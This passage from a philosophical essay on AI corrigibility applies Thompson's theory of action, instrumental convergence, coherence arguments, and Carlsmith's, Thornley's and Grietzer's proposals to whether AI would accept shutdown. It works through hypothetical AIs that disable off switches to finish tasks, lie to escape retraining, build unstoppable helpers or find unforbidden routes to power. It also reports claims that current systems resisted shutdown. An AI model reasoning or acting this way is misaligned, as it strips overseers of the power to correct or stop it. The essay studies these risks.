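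It follows that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Sharadin accepts that the argument is valid and assumes its first premise, which is widely held. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella, but not one full of holes, because that would not promote her goal. He points out that other philosophers have used similar arguments to reach more comforting conclusions. On one reading, Kant argued that people with all sorts of goals will sometimes need help, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another.

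The second premise is the alarming one, and we can't assess it without knowing what it means for an action to promote a goal. On probabilistic accounts, roughly, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely. On fit-based accounts, the action must fit the goal in some way. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the second premise, and that accepting either one weakens the case for it.

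The report example raises a difficulty for a probabilistic account, which must specify the alternative it compares an action with. Complying leaves a 0.6 chance of a finished report, which is lower than the chance if the AI blocks the order but presumably higher than the chance if it deletes its draft. Whether complying promotes the report therefore depends on which alternative we compare it with.

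The obvious reply is that an outcome promoter does not need a theory of promotion. It compares 0.90 with 0.60 and picks the larger, and no view about the word "promote" changes which is larger. An engineer who wants to know what a system will do need not settle whether it has a *reason* to do it. Sharadin could respond that this shows only what one system would do with numbers that suit the argument, whereas Bostrom's claim is about almost all goals. That is fair, but an overseer may be more concerned about her own system than about almost all possible ones. Sharadin's main example is also much more extreme than her case. He says that one can adapt his argument to other dangerous behaviour, such as acquiring power, but it is easier to believe that nearly every task goes better if the agent stays switched on until it finishes.

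Sharadin's argument draws on the literature about reasons, not on Thompson, and a defender of Thompson should question the premise Sharadin assumes. The friend in the kitchen has a reason to break the eggs because doing so is part of making an omelette, and we can see that without asking how much it raises the chance of an omelette. If being a part can give a reason in this way, not every reason to take a means depends on the means promoting the end. Preparatory actions are harder to treat this way, because the natural reason to give for buying eggs is that it makes an omelette more likely.

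### Dropping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), reject the view that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals because keeping a goal makes them better at achieving it. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Defenders of instrumental convergence appeal only to means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means required for any goal it has.

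Suppose that on Monday the AI aims to finish its report on Tuesday, and that it drops this goal overnight. On Monday it does everything the goal requires that day. On Tuesday it writes nothing, but it no longer has the goal, so it is not neglecting the means to anything it is aiming at.

One can object that the AI still had the goal of finishing the report when it decided to drop that goal, and it knew that the report would then not get finished. Keeping the goal was a necessary means to finishing the report, and the AI failed to take it. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that it is normally irrational to make sure that one will lack the means to one's end, but not when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then never fails at a goal it still has. This does not fully meet the objection. Failing to take the means to an end is a different fault from failing to achieve the end,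 and an agent can commit the first fault before it could have committed the second.

The objection is strongest against an outcome promoter. If the AI's goal on Monday is that there should be a report on Tuesday, then not having one on Tuesday is bad by that goal, whatever the AI wants by then. That is why the maximizer in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* never chooses to alter its utility function, and it fits with Gallow's finding of a bias towards preserving desires. The timing argument is more persuasive when the end is an action. Someone who gives up knitting a scarf, and so stops buying wool for it, may be fickle, but she has not made a mistake about how to knit a scarf.

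Neither this argument nor Sharadin's draws on Thompson, so each gives some independent support to the hope that an intelligent agent need not keep its goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler show at most that a rational agent *may* drop a goal. It may also keep the goal and resist anyone who tries to change it, and an overseer needs an agent that will accept correction when she asks. Their argument also concerns only changes of goal. If she shuts down an AI halfway through a report, its goal may stay the same even though it can no longer pursue it.

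## The case that it would still resist correction

The taxi driver had no reason to go on to the airport once his passenger had called off the trip, but four objections suggest that an AI might be harder to redirect. AI researchers have debated one of them in print, the objection that any pattern of behaviour counts as maximizing something. The other three concern how widely Thompson's form applies, the protection of unfinished actions, and actions as broad as curing cancer. These three come from applying Thompson's account to machines, not from his published critics.

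### The paperclip maximizer's reasons

Suppose Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is disabling its own off switch and someone asks it why. It could truthfully give a naive explanation: "I'm disabling the switch because I'm making paperclips." If the "because" gives the machine's reason, then by Thompson's definition the machine is making paperclips intentionally.

If Thompson is right, every intentional action has the form he describes, including the maximizer's, so we cannot use the form to tell which agents are safe. One could answer that only some agents have it in the sense that matters, namely those whose wider actions determine what they choose. But then their safety comes from whatever makes them choose this way, and Thompson does not say what that is.

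We can use Thompson's terms to say how the driver and the maximizer differ. The passenger could end the trip by changing her mind, but nobody can end the paperclip-making by telling the machine to stop. It ignores the order and is still making paperclips, so it has as much reason as before to disable the switch. Since "I'm doing A because I'm doing B" can be true whether or not B ends on request, an overseer needs to know what would end the wider action, B, and whether she can do it.

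The best reply is to accept that Thompson's form of action is not enough to make an AI accept correction, and to look to the design of its motivations as well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, describes motivations that might suit an agent of Thompson's form, though he is writing about AI safety and not the theory of action. He calls a motivation non-consequentialist if it makes the agent attend to the properties of an action rather than those of its outcome. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie. It is not trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number of lies it tells, so it might refuse to lie now even if it knows that refusing will lead it to tell five lies later.

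Carlsmith thinks an AI should follow instructions in the same way. It should check whether each action open to it follows the instructions, and reject any that doesn't. It should do so even if the instruction is to shut down, which means it won't obey later instructions. An AI that maximized its own obedience would instead ignore an order to shut down if it expected ten more orders that week, because it could then obey ten times rather than once.

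Carlsmith argues for this kind of motivation mainly because it leaves more room for error. He grants that if an AI optimizes the long-term future as hard as it can, even a slight flaw in its values could produce a world that people would find worthless. But an AI that follows instructions does not need perfect values. He compares it with an image classifier that recognizes cats reliably enough for everyday use, though it may misclassify doctored pictures that would not fool a person. Similarly, an AI might have learned a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty". That need not be dangerous if the two concepts agree in the risky situations the AI actually meets.

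This gives Thompson's defender a clearer idea of what to build, but no proven way to build it. Developers would still have to make sure that an AI's good behaviour in training carries over to situations where it could seize power. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than many people, but he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down chances to seize power.

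### Protecting an unfinished action

People often take precautions against being interrupted while they are doing something. A singer locks the studio door because she is recording a song. A cook shuts the dog out of the kitchen because he is carrying hot fat. Both explanations are naive, and neither precaution seems sinister. An AI that says "I'm disabling the switch because I'm sorting the archive" seems to be giving an explanation with the same structure.

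Some precautions are parts of the wider action. A climber who clips her rope to the rock is already climbing, and she would be climbing badly if she didn't. Locking the studio door is more like a preparatory action. Thompson's account allows for both kinds of explanation, so the objection does not depend on whether disabling a switch would be part of the wider action or preparation for it.

The AI can act to prevent correction before its overseer calls off the job. A defender will say that its reason for sorting the archive lapses when she does so, but it lapses only then. Suppose the taxi driver suspects the airline will cancel his passenger's flight, and he jams her phone so that she won't hear about it. She never changes her mind, and he drives her all the way to the airport. His reason for going there did not lapse, because he prevented the change of mind that would have ended it.

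The longer a job takes, the more such precautions help. If sorting the archive takes thirty days, and there is a 2 per cent chance each day that someone will stop the AI, it has about a 55 per cent chance of finishing (0.98³⁰). For a job of a hundred days, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. Disabling the switch on the first morning could raise either chance to nearly 100 per cent. Few other preparations would help as much, so an agent that chose its preparations by how much they raised its chance of finishing would probably disable the switch first.

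An agent of Thompson's form does not have to choose its preparations in this way. It might prepare only by getting what the action requires, as the friend in the kitchen bought eggs because she could not make an omelette without them. But making an omelette requires a working cook as much as eggs. If a robot may fetch the eggs because the omelette needs them, it is hard to see why it may not protect its power supply for the same reason.

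Thompson's account limits what can be part of sorting an archive, but not what can be preparation for it. The AI has nothing left to protect once the archive is in order, but that doesn't help an overseer who wants to stop it before then.

A better limit comes from describing the wider action more carefully. The driver who jams the phone is still driving his passenger to the airport. But if what he is doing is taking her where she wants to go, jamming her phone is not preparation for that, because it makes him more likely to take her somewhere she does not want to be. Similarly, an AI might be sorting the archive for as long as its overseer wants it sorted. Preventing her from saying she has changed her mind would not help it do that.

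This is the best answer to the objection, but the limit comes from what the agent is doing, not from the form of the explanation. Thompson's form applies equally to an AI that is simply sorting the archive, and such an AI may be easier to produce by accident. Carlsmith reports that current AI systems have sometimes deceived people or resisted shutdown, and he lists completing the task among their apparent goals.

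### Curing cancer

"Curing cancer" gives a researcher far less guidance than "making an omelette" gives a cook, because it specifies a result and leaves the means open. The researcher might screen drugs, lobby for money or take over a rival's laboratory, and any of these could be a step towards curing cancer if it leads to a cure.

An AI whose widest action was curing cancer would need some way to choose among these steps, and that description gives it little basis for choosing except how likely each step is to lead to a cure. It could therefore end up promoting an outcome even though every explanation it gave had Thompson's form, including "I'm taking over the laboratory because I'm curing cancer." Specifying that the AI wants *to cure* cancer, rather than wanting there to be a cure, would not help because, as with the report, an agent that maximized its chance of completing the job itself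 would be even harder to stop.

One remedy is to leave the widest actions to people. The researcher is curing cancer, and the AI is testing four thousand compounds on a sample of tumour cells. The testing has a known procedure and a clear end, and "because it is curing cancer" is never the reason for anything the AI does. But the researcher must then decide which tests to run, which may be the part she most needs help with. Carlsmith thinks AIs with short-term aims could be useful for many jobs, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour and helping with alignment research. But he accepts that people will also want some AIs to pursue results over several years.

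For those AIs, Carlsmith's view of instructions suggests a more ambitious remedy. Suppose an AI is working on a cure because someone told it to. Carlsmith calls its pursuit of the cure "constitutively instrumental", because pursuing the cure is what following the instruction consists in. The AI doesn't value the cure for its own sake or as a means to some further result. He compares it to a virtuous person who tries hard to save children's lives because that is what being virtuous involves.

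The relation between curing cancer and doing what the overseer asked is close to Thompson's relation between a part and a whole. The AI could say, "I'm curing cancer because I'm doing what you asked", which makes doing what she asked the wider action. The overseer could then end the work on the cure by withdrawing her request. This AI is a more promising candidate for an agent of Thompson's form than one whose widest action is curing cancer. It also doesn't have to weigh obedience against the cure, because its only reason to pursue the cure is that it is doing what she asked.

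While the instruction stands, the AI searches for effective ways to cure cancer, and some of them may make the instruction harder to withdraw. The overseer can also tell it not to lie to her or resist shutdown, but Carlsmith concedes that an AI with long-term goals may then look for a route that her rules do not forbid, a difficulty known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". For example, an AI that will not lie might find a way to take control without lying. A longer list of forbidden actions may also have gaps, and the AI may be better than its overseer at finding them.

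Carlsmith points out that this argument does not depend on the AI having bad values or strange concepts. If it works, it also predicts that an AI with ideal human morals would take over the world in some way that broke none of its moral rules. This could mean that the argument proves too much, or that a sufficiently powerful AI would have so many routes to control that no set of rules could block them all.

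Carlsmith also worries about how much weight an AI should give the rules. If it is only somewhat averse to lying, it will lie when enough is at stake. If it treats the rule as absolute, it may become so preoccupied with the slightest chance that something it says counts as a lie that it is of little use for anything else. He therefore prefers a large but finite weight. This raises the same difficulty as the report example, in which the overseer had to make obedience valuable enough without knowing how much the AI valued reports.

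Carlsmith's reply to the problem of unblocked routes is that people can also restrict what an AI is able to do. The problem is worst for a system that could take over easily and in many ways. An AI with only a few risky routes to power might have some reason to try one and still decide against it, because it dislikes what the attempt would involve or what would happen if it failed. This is somewhat reassuring about systems of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith most wants people to make safe, but less so about an AI that can do whatever it likes.

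### Any behaviour maximizes something

The remaining objection is that an agent of Thompson's form must be a maximizer anyway, whatever its reasons look like. Suppose that an overseer tells an AI to stop, and it can either stop or carry on. Whichever it does, we can write down a function that it has maximized:

| What the AI does after the order | Function fitted to an AI that stops | Function fitted to an AI that carries on |
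|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 0 |
| Carries on | 0 | 1 |

The same trick works for an agent's whole life. If we give 1 to the complete history in which the agent does everything it actually does, and 0 to every other history, the agent gets the highest possible score. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, which credits the AI researcher Rohin Shah with discussing the point, concludes that any history of behaviour could belong to a perfectly coherent agent, because the agent might rank that history above every other.

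This does not imply that the agent seeks power. The function fitted to the AI that stops gives stopping the highest score, even if the AI never runs again. Disabling the switch would score 0 because it is not what the AI does, and surviving longer or gathering resources would not raise the score either. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. We can describe it as maximizing a function that ranks those exact twitches highest, but we would not expect it to take over the world in order to twitch.

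A function that fits each of a safe agent's choices, taken one at a time, could still be a dangerous goal to give an AI. Suppose engineers build an AI to calculate and maximize its total score, with one point for each order it obeys. This AI, the obedience maximizer described earlier, will refuse an order to shut down today so that it can obey ten orders later. The engineers could keep rewarding obedience but make a single act of disobedience forfeit all future points, and then the AI would shut down.

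### Whether capable agents become outcome promoters

Redescription leaves open the possibility that intelligent agents tend to become outcome promoters in the ordinary sense. This view is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), particularly Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith objects that this is not enough to make an AI try to take over. The AI must also want those resources enough to outweigh its reasons for not trying, unless taking over would have almost no downside for it.

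Yudkowsky has also defended the view with coherence arguments. Elliott Thornley, whose theorem about a shutdown button came up earlier, criticizes these in *There are no coherence theorems* and sets out the usual argument as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs will not pursue dominated strategies.
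3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AIs as maximizing expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. People who give this argument usually add that such AIs will seek power and resist shutdown. Thornley objects that the first premise is false, because none of the theorems that people cite states it. The best known, von Neumann and Morgenstern's, states that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, and it makes no claim about dominated strategies.

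Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He describes someone who has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. But she may well still have no preference after the dollar is added. In that case, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

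The standard argument against such gaps is that a series of choices can leave an agent with an option it likes less than one it turned down. Suppose an AI prefers writing a careful report to writing a careless one, but has a gap between shutting down and writing either. It could pass up the careful report for a choice between shutting down and writing the careless one, and then write the careless one. Thornley answers that the AI can avoid this with a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After passing up the careful report, it could then shut down but not write the careless one. This policy never requires the AI to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices it will face.

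Critics reply that real agents seldom know what choices are coming. Thornley answers that a loss may then be due to the agent's ignorance and not to any defect in its preferences. That is a good defence of the agent's rationality, but training may still penalize an AI for its losses whatever their source, and so gradually remove the gaps in its preferences.

Another critic, in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, compares Thornley's title to a claim that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Arrow's theorem about voting also rests on assumptions that one can reject, and nobody denies that it is a theorem. Thornley answers that he uses "coherence theorem" as earlier authors defined it, to mean a theorem that states the first premise. The critic is right that a theorem may have disputable assumptions. But Arrow's theorem states the conclusion that people draw from it,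 whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's does not state that agents who violate its axioms will pursue dominated strategies.

Thornley later used incomplete preferences in a proposal for AIs that allow people to shut them down. The AI would have preferences between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, but not between those in which it runs for different lengths. It would prefer a careful report to a careless one if both took a day, but it would not give anything up to run for a week instead of a day. This would supply the limit on preparation that Thompson's account lacks. Such an AI could sort an archive without having any reason to disable its off switch, even though someone might stop it before it finished.

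One critic of this proposal objects that we can redescribe the AI as having complete preferences if we count the alternatives it has already turned down as part of each outcome. Thornley grants this, but denies that it is a problem for him. Suppose someone pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. She has wasted her money if she cares only about flavours, but not if she enjoys that sequence of swaps. We have to say which of these she cares about before we can use a coherence argument to predict that she will stop. So the critic can call Thornley's AI a maximizer, but that gives us no reason to expect it to resist shutdown.

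The same critic raises a more practical problem. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips needs a helper, and coding one that accepts shutdown takes 99,000 keystrokes, while coding an ordinary maximizer takes only 55,000. The AI might build the maximizer to save time, with no intention of resisting anyone, and the helper could keep running after people switched off the AI. An agent of Thompson's form could do the same, since building a helper is an ordinary preparatory action. Carlsmith considers a similar case, in which an AI that will not lie builds another that will. He suggests that a good enough method of preventing other rogue behaviour would prevent this too. That seems reasonable if the AI understands why it should not resist shutdown, but less so if it has only learned not to protect itself.

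Carlsmith also doubts that coherence arguments rule out non-consequentialist agents. An agent that refuses to lie may have consistent preferences each time it chooses. On Monday it cares a great deal about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday about not lying on Tuesday. We can represent it as maximizing a different function each day, and he sees nothing in the theorems that forbids this. Even if such an agent is open to some losses in principle, they may be too small to matter. Carlsmith remarks that people who want to be more successful usually gain more from working on their charisma or energy than from making themselves immune to clever bets.

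Carlsmith thinks the MIRI view has a better argument, one that does not use theorems. An AI that must make money without breaking the law will sometimes make less than one that is willing to break it. The more effectively it pursues money, the more often the law will get in its way, and the more it would gain by finding a way around it. Carlsmith also takes seriously the idea that accepting correction may be unnatural for an advanced mind, which might by default prefer to pursue its own ends, but he regards this mainly as a restatement of the worry about instrumental convergence.

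Training may add to this pressure. A defender of the MIRI view can admit that a twitching creature is perfectly coherent and point out that no company would keep it. Developers want systems that get results, so they grade them by results and keep the ones that do well. This is a good reason to expect many capable agents to lean toward promoting outcomes, though it does not show that all of them must. Carlsmith answers that companies also have reason to want AIs that follow instructions, including instructions to work safely. How far an AI comes to promote outcomes may therefore depend on what its developers reward. If they reward only finished reports, for example, they should not expect it to learn to stop writing one when someone asks.

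## Practices as the widest actions, and Grietzer's proposal for AI

Suppose developers train an AI to follow instructions. It is screening compounds because it is curing cancer, and it is curing cancer because it is doing what its overseer asked. If we ask why it is doing what she asked, it could name a wider action, such as helping her laboratory, but we could then ask why it is doing that. Hurley suggests that Thompson may have meant the last part of *Life and Action*, on practices, as the beginning of an answer.

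### Keeping a promise

A woman gets up at five to drive her neighbour to the station because she promised. Thompson is interested in cases where that is her only reason, and she isn't doing it because she likes him or wants a favour in return. He calls these acts of fidelity. The most puzzling ones occur in "tight corners", where the act would be imprudent or blameworthy if she had not promised. For example, she may badly need the sleep, and a taxi might suit the neighbour nearly as well. Thompson does not hold that people should keep every promise. Laitinen (2015) points out in *Practices as 'Actual' Sources of Goodness of Actions* that some promises should be broken because keeping them would have dire consequences.

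Suppose a woman is taking someone to the station and explains why by saying "I promised." A naive explanation cites an action still under way, as when a cook says she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. The woman's explanation is not naive, because she finished promising last week. We could supply a wider action by saying that she is keeping her promise, which she will have done once they reach the station. But keeping it need not be a stage of anything larger, such as protecting her reputation. Thompson explains her act by the practice of promising, which the act expresses.

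Nobody can complete a practice. People finish making an omelette when it is on the plate, but they never finish promising, however many promises they keep. Testa (2015) explains in *Some Consequences of Michael Thompson's Life and Action for Social Philosophy* that, in Thompson's view, a practice remains the same through a potentially unlimited series of acts. It is also actual, meaning it exists only insofar as people act on it and are disposed to do so.

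So the practice of promising gives the woman nothing to finish, although a flat tyre could still stop her from keeping this promise. Being switched off could likewise stop an AI from keeping a promise to sort an archive, so the AI might resist it as strongly as one that simply wanted the archive sorted. But the person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it, which would help an overseer. If the neighbour rings at five to say that he is staying at home, the woman can go back to bed without breaking her word.

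Thompson contrasts practices with principles, which he thinks can affect what people do only if someone accepts them. A false principle could influence people just as well as a true one. Someone brought up to keep her word may keep it when that is difficult without endorsing any principle, and may even regret keeping it. Laitinen thinks the contrast is less sharp, because people who take part in a practice must also treat certain considerations as reasons.

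One could instead explain the woman's drive to the station by her disposition to keep promises. In *Two Forms of Practical Generality* (2001), the essay that became this part of the book, Thompson predicts that comparing practices with dispositions will reveal an underlying kinship. In the book he goes further and says that a good disposition is the practice under another name, and is the same for everyone who has it. On this view, we need to mention facts about a particular person only when she breaks her promises. Testa objects that each person takes part in many practices and has to acquire the habits they require, so her disposition cannot be identical with any of those practices. His objection is especially strong for AI, because a developer has to get the habit into a particular system even though millions of people already keep promises.

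### Acting on a practice and acting for its benefits

Thompson develops his view by criticizing Rawls (1955), who in *Two Concepts of Rules* distinguished justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. The distinction was meant to help utilitarians, who seem committed to breaking a promise whenever that would do slightly more good. Salvatore (2015) explains in *Thompson on Rawls and Practices* that Rawls thought usefulness could justify having the practice of promising, but that someone who has promised may not then calculate whether keeping her word is useful. If a man says he is hurrying to repay a friend because he promised to pay today, someone who knows about promising and still asks why he is paying has not understood him.

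Rawls modelled practices on games, in which the practice can give a player reasons that do not come from the result she wants. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a squash player whose opponent's head is between her racquet and the ball has a reason to stop and replay the point, even though hitting him would win her the point.

But Thompson thinks the comparison with games makes Rawls's idea of a practice too broad. Squash players have to follow the rules only if they want to keep playing, whereas the woman who drives her neighbour to the station is supposed to be acting *well*, because the goodness of promising passes to her act. Salvatore doubts that this is a difference in kind. Games have fouls and referees, and many ordinary customs, such as shaking hands and stopping at red lights, seem to lie between squash and promising.

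Thompson also describes a person who keeps a promise only because she thinks promising is a good practice for a society to have. According to Thompson, she merely simulates keeping a promise in the full sense. Laitinen finds this too strict. He imagines a man, Jack, who has noticed that some of our practices are sexist and wonders whether promising is one of them. Jack concludes that it is not and goes on keeping his promises, though he would try to stop if he changed his mind. It seems wrong to say that Jack is only simulating. Laitinen suggests that a person simulates a practice only if the thought of its merits is all that moves him.

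This distinction affects whether an AI would accept correction. When its overseer asks it to stop, an AI might stop because she asked, or because it has worked out that letting people correct AI systems is generally beneficial. The two AIs could behave the same way for years. But if the second AI concluded that correction was doing more harm than good, it would have no reason to stop, and neither would a sincere reformer like Jack.

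A practice also has to be definite enough for people to tell when someone is following it. Thompson holds that there is one practice of promising, which a whole society might misunderstand, while Rawls allowed for several, with different rules about when a promise lapses. Salvatore asks how we can tell a different practice from a misunderstood one. People who agree that there should be punishment may disagree about the death penalty, and it would be odd to say that one side doesn't understand what punishment is. Similarly, an AI might accept correction except in what it considers emergencies. Its overseer would say that the AI had misunderstood the practice, but the AI might think it had a better version. The AI could even be right, since departures from a standard are sometimes improvements. Yellow finches mate in the spring, and Hurley asks whether one that also mates in the autumn is defective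 or better off.

### Practices that lead to more of themselves

Grietzer builds his proposal for AI on a more demanding idea of a practice. He defines a practice as a network of actions, dispositions to act, criteria for evaluating actions, and resources. Actions that score highly by these criteria must reliably, though not always, cause more high-scoring actions later.

Grietzer's main example is mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has observed that good work of one kind, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to good work of other kinds, such as a stronger theorem or a clearer definition. Tao also thinks that the best mathematics is part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and encouraging later ones. Grietzer concludes that a mathematician need not choose between doing excellent mathematics and promoting it, because the most excellent mathematical work she could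 do today will usually also do the most for mathematics in future. He calls this the material efficacy condition, and a practice has to meet it to have its own standard of excellence. It can fail in unusual cases. If a billionaire offered to give 100 billion dollars to mathematical research on condition that Jacob Lurie, a leading mathematician, do some long division by hand, the long division would do the most for mathematics without being excellent mathematics.

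Grietzer sums up the resulting way of acting as "promote x x-ingly". Someone devoted to kindness cares whether she and other people will be kind in future, but she tries to bring this about only by kind means. He gives an argument and an example to show that this works better than promoting kindness, truth or democracy by any available means. The argument, from the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, is about scientists who care only about maximizing truth. If they are sure of a theory, they have reason to spread it by fraud, and a community of such scientists would be worse at finding the truth. The example is a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and increases the police budget whenever they report an enemy. The police then have an interest in finding enemies, and may distort the policy they were supposed to serve.

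These examples support the formula for people, who cannot foresee everything their schemes will lead to, but they are less persuasive for a very capable AI. Grietzer admits that a "god-like optimizer" able to simulate the future of whole civilizations might not be deterred. And an AI that promoted honesty honestly only because it expected this to produce the most honesty would still be promoting an outcome, and would lie if it came to expect that lying would produce more.

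The material efficacy condition doesn't rule out bad practices either. In a blood feud, each killing reliably provokes another, and the families may have exacting standards for how to carry one out. Grietzer accepts that some forms of "anti-excellence" can spread themselves. So his definition doesn't answer Hurley's worry that a vicious practice also supplies a standard. A developer would still have to choose which practices an AI should learn.

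### Corrigibility as a manner of acting

Grietzer rejects two designs for a corrigible AI. An AI with the goal of being as corrigible as possible over its lifetime would have reason to seize power, because people might otherwise modify it to be less corrigible. He expects that a sufficiently advanced AI with only a rule, such as never to refuse a direct order, would find a way around the rule or get rid of it. He therefore proposes that corrigibility should be a manner of acting, like kindness or care, which he calls an "adverbial practice". People drive and cook carefully rather than setting aside time to be careful, and an AI could similarly write reports and sort archives *corrigibly*.

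Requiring an AI to act corrigibly limits how it may prepare for a task, because the requirement covers preparations too. Thompson's account of action sets no such limit. Disabling the off switch might be a sensible way to prepare for thirty days of sorting, but the requirement rules it out because it isn't corrigible.

Grietzer also offers a first attempt at a decision rule. The agent scores each available action on how well it exemplifies some quality, then adds a score for how much of that quality the agent can expect in its own later actions. Both scores are capped, the second at a lower limit. Suppose the quality is transparency, the limits are 10 and 3, and developers ask an AI about a fault in its reasoning. If it tells the truth, they may retrain it in a way that happens to make it more secretive. If it lies, it will escape retraining and can be open with them for years.

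| What the AI does | Transparency now (up to 10) | Transparency later (up to 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Lies to escape retraining | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The AI tells the truth, but it might lie if the second score had no upper limit. If telling the truth led to 5 points of later transparency and lying led to 1,000, the totals would be 14 and 1,001. One way to impose the limit is to convert an amount *F* of later transparency into a score of 3*F*/(*F* + 10). Then 5 points become 1, 1,000 points become about 2.97, and no amount reaches 3.

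Since the second score adds at most 3 points, the AI will never give up more than 3 points of transparency now for more later. It may make small sacrifices, such as putting off an awkward disclosure until the overseer has time to deal with it. If waiting scores 8 now and 2.5 later, the total of 10.5 beats the 10 for disclosing immediately. If we score corrigibility in the same way, the AI will also accept being shut down. Complying might score 9 now and 0 later, since the AI will not act again, while resisting scores at most 1 now and 3 later.

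However, the limit guarantees honesty only if a sufficiently honest option is available. Suppose the AI has to keep a patient's diagnosis confidential, and the most transparent thing it can do is give an evasive answer, which scores 3 now and nothing later. The lie then scores higher, at almost 4. Grietzer assumes there is almost always an action that is both very transparent and good for later transparency. That is plausible for everyday decisions, but people sometimes face Thompson's tight corners, where doing the right thing has little else to recommend it.

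The rule also covers only one quality, and an AI with a job to do will care about something besides transparency or corrigibility. The archive-sorting AI has about a 55 per cent chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone, and nearly 100 per cent if it disables the switch. Suppose leaving the switch alone scores 9 for corrigibility and disabling it scores 1. If we add the value of a sorted archive to these scores, weighted by the chance of finishing, the AI will disable the switch once that value exceeds about 18 points, because the extra 45 per cent chance of finishing is then worth more than the 8 points it loses. The same difficulty arose when the overseer tried to make obedience outweigh a finished report.

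Grietzer could answer that the AI should sort the archive the way a good mathematician does mathematics. It would score each action by how good a piece of archiving it is, and would not value the sorted archive as a separate outcome. Disabling a switch is not good archiving, so the AI would gain nothing by doing it. This design is better, but it works only if we can say which actions belong to the practice.

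### Doing mathematics with the whole Earth

Grietzer tests his proposal on this question. He imagines an AI devoted to mathematics that tries to influence the future only by producing excellent mathematical work. A human mathematician picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines to help her concentrate. We would hardly call all of these "doing mathematics". An AI mathematician might open a programming console, search the web for new papers or harvest the Earth for computing power, and all of these would count as doing mathematics if everything that helps it prove theorems does.

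We could draw the boundary more tightly, so that the practice includes only reasoning about mathematics. But then the AI would not even be allowed to search for papers, and somebody else would have to provide everything it needs. Grietzer thinks the question of where the boundary lies is complicated but not meaningless. A practice may have a natural unity, as an organism does, that lets us distinguish its own development from what outsiders supply.

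His solution is to pair each practice with a *support practice*, which handles maintenance and resources and has its own standards. A couples' therapist, for example, is closely involved in a relationship without being part of it, and she can help well or badly. Coaching athletes and building offices for mathematicians are also support practices. In Thompson's terms, the support practice takes over the preparatory actions. Shopping for eggs then has its own standards, and a good shopper does not buy all the eggs in the shop to guard against running out.

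Yet a support practice may not protect the people it doesn't serve. Grietzer imagines an AI therapist that looks after one couple's marriage on Mars and harvests the Earth for computing power to give them better therapy. It may be an excellent therapist to the couple. He considers giving such an AI the wider job of supporting human flourishing as a whole, which would include everyone, but he doubts that this is still a recognizable practice.

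So Grietzer turns to general virtues, which apply to every practice and every support practice. He wants the AI to do mathematics, and obtain computers for it, carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully and honestly. Applying for a grant would score well on all of these, and harvesting the Earth would score terribly. This answers the hard case, but it relies almost entirely on the virtues, and the boundaries of mathematics contribute little. An AI with the same virtues and an ordinary goal of proving theorems might be nearly as safe, provided that the virtues governed how it pursued that goal.

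It also matters whether the virtues meet the material efficacy condition for an AI. Kindness spreads among people partly because they remember it and return it. Transparency could work similarly, if overseers give a transparent AI better feedback and this helps it become more transparent. It is less clear that accepting correction makes an AI more likely to accept it later, because the overseer might use her power to make the AI less corrigible, by mistake or on purpose.

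Under Grietzer's proposal, developers would reward an AI's actions for a quality such as niceness, using a model to score them. The habit would have to carry over to new situations, and acting well would have to bring the AI what it needs to keep acting well. Grietzer compares two people who want to be great actors. One becomes President of the United States first, because directors will then be interested. The other starts in a regional theatre, where acting well brings her better directors and more skill, but not a president's general power. He thinks training should favour the second route.

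Grietzer adds that for every skill a useful AI needs, there must be a way to improve at the skill without getting worse at the virtue. Perhaps the most effective engineering manager is ruthless, but a nice manager can still improve, because there are many good ways to manage people nicely. This may be true of management, but it is harder to see how an AI could keep getting better at deceiving a hostile negotiator while remaining just as honest. Grietzer reports no experiments, so whether training can meet these conditions for transparency or corrigibility is an open question.

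### How much of the proposal is Thompson's

Grietzer takes the word "practice" mainly from Alasdair MacIntyre, but he is right to associate his view of rational action with Thompson, since Thompson also explains actions by the larger wholes they belong to.

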